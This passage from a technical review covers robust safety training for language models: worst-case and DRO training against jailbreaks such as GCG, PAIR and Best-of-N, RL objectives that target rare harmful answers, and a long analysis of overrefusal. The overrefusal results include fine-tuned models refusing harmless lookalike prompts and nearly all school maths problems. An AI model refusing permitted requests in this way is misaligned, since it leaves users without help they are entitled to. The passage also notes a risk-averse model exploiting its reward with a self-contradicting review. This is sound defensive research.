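Hu and colleagues' Distributional Adversarial Training, described in the first section, broadens the training data further by perturbing the embeddings of prompts from a diffusion model.

The theoretical argument assumes that the loss never exceeds M in absolute value and that the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful answer differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of at most ε on average. The expected loss on generated prompts then differs from the expected loss on real ones by at most 2Mε, which is 1 when M = 5 and ε = 0.1. Nobody knows the real value of ε, however. The method also keeps only 16 of every 1,000 generated prompts, and the guarantee does not apply directly to this filtered set because it covers the diffusion model's full output.

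Hu and colleagues tested the result on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Their attacks included Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting, which uses a diffusion model as their training method does. The table shows ASR on Llama-3-8B and compliance on XSTest, in per cent. MixAT here is the version that also trains on GCG attacks.

| Method | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
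|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The share of behaviours on which any attack worked fell from 88% with CAT to 36% with the method, with no further loss of compliance. (The compliance figures are not comparable with those in *MixAT*, where the undefended model scored 98% on XSTest.) But almost all of the improvement was on the inpainting attack. On the other four attacks, the method and CAT were within five points of each other. The inpainting test favours the method because inpainting resembles the way the training prompts were made, even though the harmful behaviours came from a different collection.

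The evidence from Qwen2.5-14B is broader. With the new method, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT. The new method also beat CAT on GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. Its compliance rate was 46.4%, below CAT's 54.4% and the undefended model's 74.8%. The main results for both models leave out past-tense and translated requests, the examples that motivated the work.

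Generated prompts and embedding perturbations protect against different attacks, as the row for generated prompts without perturbations shows. The new prompts alone reduced the success rate of inpainting attacks from 98% to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%. Perturbations reduced the success rate of Best-of-N but did little against inpainting.

Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts generated for each harmful behaviour, and another on the 16 least effective. With compliance held equal, the first resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours and the second on 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, better than training on 16 ineffective ones. These results are strong evidence that difficulty matters, but the least effective prompts out of 1,000 may have little to do with the harmful request. A comparison with 16 random prompts would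 show more clearly how much a developer gains by choosing the hardest.

### A worst case over the model's parameters

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, argue that changes to the data or its weights are not enough. In their view, safety training is also fragile because small changes to a model's parameters can undo it. Their method, ShaPO, therefore looks for the worst case among nearby parameters. If S is a chosen subset of the parameters and r is the size of the permitted change, the objective is

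$$
\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon_S\|\le r} L(\theta+\epsilon_S)\;\approx\;\min_\theta\ \big\{L(\theta)+r\,\|\nabla_S L(\theta)\|\big\}.
$$

This resembles the small-radius approximation for Wasserstein DRO, except that the gradient is with respect to parameters, not embeddings. The nominal data distribution stays the same.

To choose the subset, the researchers train a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to separate safe from unsafe answers, then select the 1% of neurons that align best with the direction the classifier finds. In an initial test, changing fewer than 0.5% of neurons produced over 80% of the worst-case increase in loss. Every fifth training step, ShaPO moves the selected parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. On Llama-3-8B, this increased training time from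 46 to 89 minutes.

The models were trained on safety preferences from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested on harmful requests from four others. For Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 22.85% with DPO and 2.09% with Dr.DPO, an existing robust version of DPO. The rate was 1.37% with ShaPO, or 0.70% when ShaPO also used scores from a reward model.

Dr.DPO is a DRO baseline, but it doesn't support putting more weight on hard examples. It is designed for preference data with wrong labels, and its loss applies the exponential to the negative of the DPO loss. At the setting used here, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability that the model already gives to its label, so the pairs that are easiest for the model get the most weight. WARDEN instead gives more weight to harder examples, which suits data with reliable labels.

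The ablations separate the contributions of the loss, the reward model and the search over parameters. These are average ASRs on the four unfamiliar datasets according to two different judge models:

| Training | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 28.78% | 16.91% |
| DPO with parameter search | 26.31% | 14.12% |
| DPO with reward model | 17.33% | 7.02% |
| DPO with reward model and parameter search | 15.98% | 6.26% |
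| Dr.DPO | 3.72% | 0.45% |
| Dr.DPO with reward model | 2.25% | 0.35% |
| Dr.DPO with reward model and parameter search | 1.30% | 0.09% |

The parameter search lowers ASR in every pair of rows, but by less than three points. Switching from DPO to Dr.DPO lowers it by 25 points on the first judge and 16 on the second. These results support using the parameter search as an addition. Because changing how the loss treats the data made by far the largest difference, they do not support the stronger claim that data-based methods leave most of the problem unsolved.

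Yang and colleagues do not report a test on harmless requests, so overrefusal may account for some of the low attack success rates. Scores on fixed attacks can also overstate robustness to attackers who adapt. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found this in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* when they trained a separate attacker against each defended model.

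## How is worst-case training done in reinforcement learning?

Methods such as WARDEN train the model towards a fixed refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from the scores of its own answers. Because these answers are sampled randomly, the same model may refuse a jailbreak nine times and comply on the tenth. Worst-case training can therefore focus on the worst prompts, the worst answers to one prompt, or the worst parts of one answer. Most experiments with these objectives concern mathematics, programming or the tone of a text, not refusals.

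### Worst prompts, worst answers and worst passages

Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Two of the objectives are:

$$
\underbrace{\max_\theta\,\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]}_{\text{worst prompts}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\max_\theta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat P}\Big[\min_{R\in\mathcal R_x}\mathbb E_{y\sim R}[r(x,y)]\Big]}_{\text{worst answers}}
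$$

Here 𝓡ₓ is a set of distributions close to the model's own distribution of answers to x. The worst-prompt objective still averages over the answers to each prompt, so a rare but very harmful answer hardly affects it. The worst-answer objective averages over prompts, so it can give too little weight to a prompt that the model always handles rather badly. The worst-passage objective splits each answer into passages and lets their weights vary.

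The three can give different results, as in this invented example. Three models each answer one plain harmful request and one role-play jailbreak, and each answer gets a safety score from 0 to 10.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers to the plain request | always 10 | 8, but 0 one time in ten | always 6 |
| Answers to the jailbreak | always 5 | 8, but 0 one time in ten | always 6 |
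| Scores of the two halves of an answer | equal | equal | 10, then 2 |
| Average score | **7.5** | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Average on the worst prompt | 5.0 | **7.2** | 6.0 |
| Worst tenth of answers to any prompt | 5.0 | 0.0 | **6.0** |
| Worst half of any answer | **5.0** | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Model B is best on the worst prompt, but someone who sends the same request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer that scores 0. Model C's answers are the most consistent, but each one opens with a refusal and then reveals some of the harmful detail.

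### How Prompt-GDRO reweights prompts

Prompt-GDRO, from *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applies group DRO to prompts that the algorithm sorts by difficulty during training. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

Each time the algorithm visits a prompt, it samples eight answers and checks whether at least one is correct. It averages these results over recent visits and assigns the prompt to one of ten bins, from almost never solved (bin 0) to almost always solved (bin 9). A prompt changes bin only when its average crosses a boundary by some margin, so noise doesn't keep moving it back and forth.

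The algorithm then takes the mean loss of the prompts in each bin and smooths it over time. If S_b is the score of bin b and L_b its latest mean loss, the published settings give

$$
S_b\leftarrow 0.88\,S_b+0.12\,L_b,\qquad \omega_b=e^{0.65\,S_b},
$$

with the weight ω_b capped at 15. After a sudden change in the loss, the score covers about half the distance in six steps. Old losses fade, unlike in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, where a group's weight depends on its total loss since the start. The weighting is fairly soft: a bin whose score is one unit higher than another's gets 1.9 times the weight.

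Finally, the weights enter the GRPO update. GRPO gives each of the n answers to a prompt an advantage, which measures how much better its reward is than the average for that prompt:

$$
A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_n)+\varepsilon}.
$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and the other three each have about −0.58. Prompt-GDRO multiplies these advantages by ω_b, so training changes the model more on prompts in heavily weighted bins. It doesn't change which prompts are in each batch.

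#### Do the scores measure difficulty?

The published formula for the loss makes this doubtful. The advantages of the answers to one prompt sum to zero. Before the model has updated on a batch, the GRPO loss on each answer is minus its advantage plus a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The mean loss on every prompt therefore equals that penalty, whether the model answered correctly one time in four or three times in four. The mean departs from this value only as the model takes steps on the batch. If the code follows the formula, the bin scores are a poor measure of how often the model fails.

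The bin's size may matter more, because the researchers also divided each bin's loss by its share of the batch. This would fit the pattern they report. Early in training, the weights favoured the rare prompts that the model solved more often than most. In the largest model, most prompts eventually moved into the high bins, and the weights shifted slightly towards the low ones.

#### Results on mathematics

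The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They report pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, on benchmarks that are also mostly mathematical:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.74% | 55.68% | 9.74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.31% | 63.70% | 13.13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.04% | 67.60% | 8.96% |

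The absolute gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. They are similar across the three model sizes, but each comes from the best checkpoint of a run and has no error bar. A smaller test on the MATH benchmark measured the worst group directly. In that group, the share of single answers that were correct was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a standard form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

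### Why more weight does nothing when every answer fails

GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If every answer fails or every answer succeeds, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so multiplying the advantages by 15 has no effect. The drift penalty still has a gradient on such prompts, but it only pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, and Prompt-GDRO doesn't reweight it.

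With four answers per prompt, as in these experiments, and a reward that is either right or wrong, groups without a signal are common at both ends of the scale:

| Chance that an answer succeeds | All four fail | All four succeed | Answers differ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| 99% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 3.9% |

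A worst-case objective would put the most weight on prompts in the top row, which GRPO learns least from. If the weights have to sum to one, it would also take weight away from prompts that do give a signal. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't have this problem because the developer supplies the refusal, so a jailbreak that the model almost never refuses has a high loss and a useful gradient. Evidence that extra weight on hard attacks helps in those methods therefore doesn't show that it would help in GRPO.

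Prompt-GDRO gave most weight to bins 6 to 8, which contain prompts with at least one correct answer in 60–90% of visits. If eight attempts succeed at least once that often, a single attempt succeeds only about 11–25% of the time. At those rates, 37–68% of four-answer groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Bin 0 corresponds to a success rate below about 1.3%, at which at least 95% of groups give no signal. Extra weight can therefore have an effect on prompts in bins 6 to 8, whatever caused the weights to settle there.

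Sampling more answers makes it more likely that they differ. The paper's other method, Rollout-GDRO, varies the number of answers per prompt between 2 and 12 while keeping the average at four. At a success rate of 1%, going from 4 answers to 12 raises the chance of a signal from 3.9% to 11.4%. The method sets the number for each bin. Under the accompanying theory, this number should be proportional to the square root of the gradient's variance, so a bin with four times the variance gets twice as many answers. Pass@8 rose by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2% in relative terms, about the same as with reweighting.

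### What would have to change for refusals?

The paper mentions safety only as a direction for future work, and several parts of Prompt-GDRO would need to change. Pass@8 is the wrong measure of difficulty because it counts a prompt as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, which suits proofs but not safety, where one harmful answer in eight is a failure. A jailbreak that the model refuses 30% of the time draws at least one refusal in 94% of visits, so the algorithm would treat it as nearly solved although most answers are harmful. A better measure would be how often the model refuses all eight times. A model that refuses 95% of the time does this in 66% of visits, and one that refuses 99% of the time does it in 92%, so the measure distinguishes between prompts with high refusal rates, the range that matters for safety.

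Harmful prompts may also lack a frontier like the one in mathematics, where practice can turn a problem that the model solves 15% of the time into one it solves reliably. To refuse, the model only has to learn to recognise the request, and once it does, refusals may become reliable within a few steps. The middle bins would then be nearly empty, because most prompts would be either always refused or never refused, and neither kind provides a training signal.

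If the model never refuses certain prompts, a developer could first use supervised fine-tuning to get it to refuse them sometimes, then switch to reinforcement learning. Before supervised fine-tuning, Gupta and colleagues filtered for prompts that sometimes but not always drew a harmful answer. The same filter would also select prompts that a model can learn from with GRPO.

Errors in the reward are another difficulty. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but another model usually has to judge a refusal. Suppose the model being trained refuses all four times and the judge mislabels one refusal as harmful. The mislabelled answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a real failure would get. On prompts that the trained model always refuses, rewards differ only because of the judge's mistakes, and extra weight on such prompts would amplify the effect of those mistakes.

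### Training on the worst answers in each batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) targets the model's worst answers. The method maximises the CVaR of the reward, which is the mean reward over the worst fraction α of cases. At each iteration, the model answers a batch of prompts, a fixed reward model scores the answers, and only the lowest-scoring ones enter the update. The update uses PPO, which compares each answer with a learned critic's prediction instead of with other answers to the same prompt.

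Training only on bad answers from the start would give the model few examples of success. The researchers therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive text and narrow the selection gradually. They train on the whole batch for the first i₀ iterations, then reduce the share at a constant rate until it reaches α at a chosen point near the end. In a run of 100 iterations with batches of 100 answers, i₀ = 30, α = 20% and the final share reached at iteration 95, the update uses all 100 answers until iteration 30, the worst 64 at iteration 60, and the worst 20 from iteration 95.

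The model writes one answer per prompt, so the method selects the worst prompt–answer pairs. A low score may come from an unlucky answer or from a prompt that almost always leads to a bad one. To target the worst answers to each prompt, the method would need to sample several answers per prompt and select among them separately.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method by having models continue film reviews in a positive tone, whatever the tone of the opening, or continue online comments without toxicity. The scores below are averages over the worst prompts in each test, and higher is better. Standard deviations, where the paper gives them, are across three training runs.

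| Task and model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive sentiment, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Positive sentiment, GPT-J (6B) | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Low toxicity, Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Low toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between runs. The sentiment gain on GPT-2 is less certain, and the GPT-J result comes from a single run. The toxicity tests also used a loose cut-off for the "worst" prompts, a score of +5, so the averages over those prompts may cover much of the data.

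Worst-case training raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of good texts. On film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with worst-case training for GPT-2, and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Reducing α, the fraction of cases that training focuses on, from 40% to 20% raised perplexity further, from 46.3 to 48.6, but it also raised the average reward on 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76.

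Perplexity may understate the loss of quality. In one of the paper's examples, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The reward model gives this a high score even though the review now contradicts itself. A refusal model could exploit its reward similarly, but this experiment didn't test whether it would, because the prompts were text openings rather than requests and no one attacked the trained models.

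### Learning to sample rare bad answers

Selecting the worst fifth of a batch doesn't help much once harmful answers have become very rare. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 100 will almost never contain one. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find such answers. Their method, RePULSe, then lowers the probability that the main model gives them.

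The second model aims at a distribution that favours answers with low reward but still takes account of how likely the main model is to write them:

$$
\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)} .
$$

Suppose ordinary answers have a reward of 5, and a harmful answer has a reward of −5 and a probability of 1 in 10,000. With β = 1, σ multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e¹⁰ (about 22,000), which raises its probability to 69%. The second model only approximates σ, so the method weights each sample by its probability under σ divided by its probability under the second model. Both models keep training because σ changes as the main model improves.

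This is the same exponential weighting as in KL-DRO, applied to the answers to one prompt, with the negative reward as the loss and 1/β as the temperature. The link extends to the update. RePULSe combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a term that lowers the log-probability of answers drawn from σ. For one prompt, the combined step follows the gradient of

$$
\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\alpha\,\log \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-\beta r(x,y)}\big],
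$$

since differentiating the logarithm gives exactly the average of ∇ log π_θ under σ. (Here α is the strength of the extra term, not the CVaR fraction.) Up to a constant factor, the second part of the objective is the worst-case reward over distributions of answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model's own. A developer could in principle optimise it using only the main model's samples, by penalising low rewards exponentially. The practical advantage of the second model is that it finds the answers on which the penalty depends.

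#### Why not reward the best of the bad answers?

The first method tried was ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad samples, which compared each sample's reward with the average of the others. It failed because the model soon learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst. For example, if three harmful answers have rewards of −5, −4 and −3, the last one scores above the average of the other two, so the update makes it more likely. Lowering the probability of all the bad samples avoids this.

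Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse method could have a milder form of the same problem, because its critic also trains on the selected answers and may learn to predict low rewards. The gradual schedule delays this, and their results show no such collapse. The textbook CVaR gradient is safer in this respect because it compares each selected answer with the selection threshold, so it never makes a bad answer more likely.

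#### Comparison with other methods

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to complete "This man is a" with two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of a swear word from a fixed list. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

The researchers then trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. An answer counted as bad if its reward was below a low threshold. Because RePULSe needs samples from two models, they gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates to the main model. At low rates of bad answers, it still offered a better trade-off between the average return and the rate of bad answers than PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler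 reinforcement learning method), REINFORCE with an exponential penalty on low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that samples only from the main model.

None of these baselines trained directly on CVaR. The researchers regard Chaudhary and colleagues' method as a variant of the version that samples only from the main model, but they did not run it. They evaluated the finished models with CVaR, and RePULSe again gave the better trade-off. For the smaller model, this CVaR was the average return on the worst 0.01% of answers. That is five of the 50,000 test answers per training run, though the researchers averaged over ten runs. Whether RePULSe beats a well-tuned CVaR method remains open.

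RePULSe also seemed to lower the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt. The criterion was strict, since an attack succeeded if any of 1,000 answers fell below the threshold, but the test covered only ten prompts.

RePULSe's advantage over the baselines depends on how long training lasts. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, training took longer to converge, and the baselines did better than RePULSe because they had twice as many updates. Larger models that rarely misbehave may also give the second model too few bad answers to learn from. The paper acknowledges that the second model is a hazard because its purpose is to produce harmful text.

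### Reweighting parts of an answer

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies DRO within answers, though it reweights passages rather than single tokens. The method splits each answer into at most eight passages of at least 16 tokens, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%, and computes the average PPO loss of each passage. KL or chi-square weights then emphasise passages with a high loss, which are mainly those that turned out worse than the critic predicted. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics scored 22.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark with chi-square weights on passages, 18.6% with the same weights on whole answers, and 18.0% without DRO. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, KL weights raised a Qwen model's score from 37.8% to 40.5%, but its score on HumanEval, another programming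 benchmark, fell by 2.4 points. Each result comes from one training run, and none of the tests involved harmful requests. For safety, the method would be most relevant to answers like those of Model C, which begin with a refusal and then comply, provided that the reward can identify the passage where the answer goes wrong.

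## Does training on the hardest prompts make a model refuse harmless requests?

Training on harmful prompts alone makes small models refuse many harmless requests, whether or not the prompts are the hardest ones. When the training data also include harmless prompts, choosing the hardest harmful prompts does seem to increase these refusals. The main evidence is one experiment that selected hard prompts before training and did not use DRO.

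### Refusing everything satisfies the robust term

Suppose the uncertainty set 𝒬 contains only distributions of harmful prompts, and the target answer is always a refusal. Write p(x) for the probability that the model refuses prompt x, so the loss is −log p(x). A model that refuses everything has p(x) = 1 for every prompt, and therefore

$$
\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[-\log p(x)\big]=0 .
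$$

The loss can't be negative, so no model can improve on the zero loss of one that refuses every prompt, whatever the uncertainty set's type or radius. The robust term therefore doesn't prevent overrefusal. As in average-loss training, preventing it requires something else, such as harmless training prompts or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Adding harmless prompts with an ordinary average loss helps, but DRO can still shift the balance towards refusal. To see how, suppose training can change only one number b, a general inclination to refuse that raises the log-odds of refusal equally on every prompt. Let pᵢ be the probability of refusing harmful prompt i, which has weight qᵢ, and rⱼ the probability of refusing harmless prompt j, of which there are m. If the two terms count equally, the derivative of the total loss is

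$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\Big[-\sum_i q_i\log p_i-\frac1m\sum_j\log(1-r_j)\Big]=-\sum_i q_i(1-p_i)+\frac1m\sum_j r_j .
$$

The derivative is zero when the refusal rate on harmless prompts equals the weighted compliance rate on harmful ones. In the invented example from the earlier sections, the model complies with about 5% of plain requests, 33% of role-play jailbreaks and 70% of low-resource requests. The weighted compliance rate is 12% under average-loss training, 30% under KL-DRO with a temperature of 0.5, and 70% under group DRO. If the model currently refuses 12% of harmless prompts, average-loss training does not change b. KL-DRO raises b until the two rates meet between 12% and 30%.

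Real models can also learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which makes them less likely either to answer harmful prompts or to refuse harmless ones. Giving hard prompts extra weight could improve this ability or merely make the model refuse more often, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Separating hardness from harmful-only data

Gupta and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two effects. They had the model answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset 64 times, and measured a jailbreak's hardness by its harmful rate, the share of those answers that were harmful.

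For Llama-3-8B, 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful answer and five always did, which left 2,388 in between. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had 2,488 such prompts. The researchers paired each one with a safe answer that the model itself had given, chosen at random, and used the same pairs in all the experiments. They then built five training sets:

- **Hard:** the jailbreaks in order of harmful rate, hardest first.
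- **Random:** the same jailbreaks in random order.
- **Control:** an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts with the model's own answers.
- **Hard-mixed:** the hard sequence, alternating with lookalike prompts that the model had answered.
- **Random-mixed:** the random sequence, alternating with the same lookalike prompts.

The main results come from the point when each model had trained on half of the jailbreaks, which was the hardest half in hard training and a random half in random training.

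#### How close is this to CVaR?

Training on only the hardest half of the prompts, as CVaR does with α = 50%, doubles their weight and gives the rest none. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weighting is log 2, or about 0.69, which is much higher than WARDEN's usual radius of 0.1.

Gupta and colleagues' method is hard-example selection rather than DRO proper. They ranked the prompts once, before training, whereas CVaR ranks them again whenever the model changes. If the first few hundred examples teach the model to refuse most role-play prompts, many of the remaining "hard" prompts are no longer hard, yet they keep their full weight. The researchers also measured hardness by how often prompts produced harmful answers, not by the training loss, and they dropped the prompts that always failed.

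The hardest half is also less extreme than it sounds. On the 8B model, it includes prompts that drew a harmful answer only six times in 64. Judging by the published distribution, the mean rate of harmful answers was roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in a random half.

#### Results on the larger model

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in per cent. The first column is the attack success rate (ASR) on held-out WildJailbreak prompts, and the others are refusal rates on harmless prompts.

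| Training | ASR | Lookalikes, WildJailbreak | Lookalikes, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hard-mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random-mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Without harmless data, training on the hardest harmful prompts raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes by 61 points, compared with 56 points for training on random harmful prompts. Most of the overrefusal therefore came from training only on harmful prompts, and choosing the hardest ones added about five points. On plain harmless prompts, the model trained on the hardest prompts refused slightly less often than the one trained on random prompts.

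Selecting hard prompts had a larger effect once the training data included lookalikes. It lowered the ASR by a further 2.8 points but raised refusals of lookalikes by 19.0 points on WildJailbreak and 11.4 on WildGuardMix. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts make the model more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions.

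A developer could also lower ASR by using fewer lookalikes, so hard selection is worthwhile only if it offers a better trade-off between ASR and refusals of harmless requests. One simple benchmark is to send each request at random to either the random or the random-mixed model. Sending 58% of requests to the random model would give the same 5.1% ASR as hard-mixed training, but would refuse 58% of WildJailbreak lookalikes instead of 49%. Hard selection beats this benchmark, but training on random jailbreaks with, say, one lookalike for every two jailbreaks might do better still. The researchers did not test such intermediate mixtures.

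#### Results on the smaller model

| Training | ASR | Lookalikes, WildJailbreak | Lookalikes, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 5.1 |
| Control | 11.8 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 1.1 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 |
| Random | 0.9 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 43.5 |
| Hard-mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 19.0 |
| Random-mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 13.7 |

The 3B model shows the same pattern. With harmful data only, hard and random training had almost the same effect on the attack success rate and on refusals of lookalikes. With lookalikes mixed in, hard selection lowered the attack success rate by 3.4 points and raised refusals of lookalikes by 14 to 18 points.

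Each result comes from a single training run. Hard-mixed training increased refusals of lookalikes by more than 11 points on both models and both test sets, so that effect is fairly convincing. The safety gain is less certain. On the 3B model, training on ordinary harmless prompts alone lowered the ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, and a longer control run gave 15.7%. Changes unrelated to jailbreaks can therefore shift the ASR by more than the 3.4 points that separate hard from random selection.

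The researchers tested only Llama models and chose the halfway cutoff after looking at the distribution of hardness. Their measure also doesn't account for how severe a harmful answer is, so a prompt that often draws mildly harmful answers ranks above one that occasionally draws a very dangerous answer.

### How harmless details become cues for refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism for overrefusal. Most harmful requests contain harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes an ordinary appeal for help and the task of making a video. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a refusal given the whole prompt, and the loss doesn't depend on which part of the prompt the model relies on, so the harmless parts can become "refusal triggers".

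To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from each harmful training prompt. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to retrieve documents from the cabinet legally. GPT-4o also wrote three looser versions of each prompt, the last of which could drop any detail. The table shows the percentage of these harmless prompts that an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused. In the last column, the loss on harmless examples had a coefficient of 0.8 and the loss on harmful ones 0.2.

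| Harmless version of the training prompt | Before training | Harmful data only | With harmless data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful content removed | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Same details, new wording | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| One detail dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Several details dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The model trained only on harmful data refused nearly all the prompts, so its results don't reveal the cues. The last column is more informative, since refusals became less common as the prompts differed more from the training data.

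Part of that decline may be because the looser versions also sound less suspicious. In a parallel test on Llama 2, refusals fell from 22% on the closest version to 3% on the loosest before any further training. After training, the drop was larger in percentage points, from 67% to 32%, so wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of ordinary user queries with those of the sanitised prompts. The queries that the fine-tuned model refused were closer to the sanitised prompts than those it answered were. This correlation fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that the similarity caused the refusals.

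#### Which harmless data help?

If harmless details become cues for refusal, the best remedy should be harmless prompts that contain the same details. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 sanitised prompts paired with helpful answers. These are results for the uncensored Llama-3 model, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | Alpaca | Sanitised prompts |
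|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusals, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.00 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Refusals, general queries (Koala) | 5.00 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Refusals, harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.00 | 96.00 | 56.00 |
| Refusals, hard subset of OR-Bench | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| ASR, SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |

The model trained with Alpaca refused almost every school mathematics problem, even though it had seen thousands of harmless instructions. Training with the sanitised prompts instead almost eliminated these refusals but somewhat raised the attack success rate (ASR). The two datasets also differ greatly in size, which may have changed the balance between harmful and harmless examples during training.

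Another comparison varied how closely the harmless data matched the harmful prompts. When the researchers replaced the sanitised prompts with versions that dropped one detail, refusals of Koala queries rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, while the SORRY-Bench ASR fell from 7.95% to 3.46%. The sanitised prompts, which were the closer match, reduced overrefusal, but the model also complied with more harmful requests. The lookalikes in Gupta and colleagues' mixed training sets had a similar effect on prompts written like jailbreaks.

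Reinforcement learning produced fewer refusals of ordinary requests. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model answered every mathematics problem and refused 6.67% of Koala queries, but it refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Sanitised prompts reduced the OR-Bench refusal rate to 57.09% but raised the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.22% to 25.33%.

#### Reweighting can create a cue

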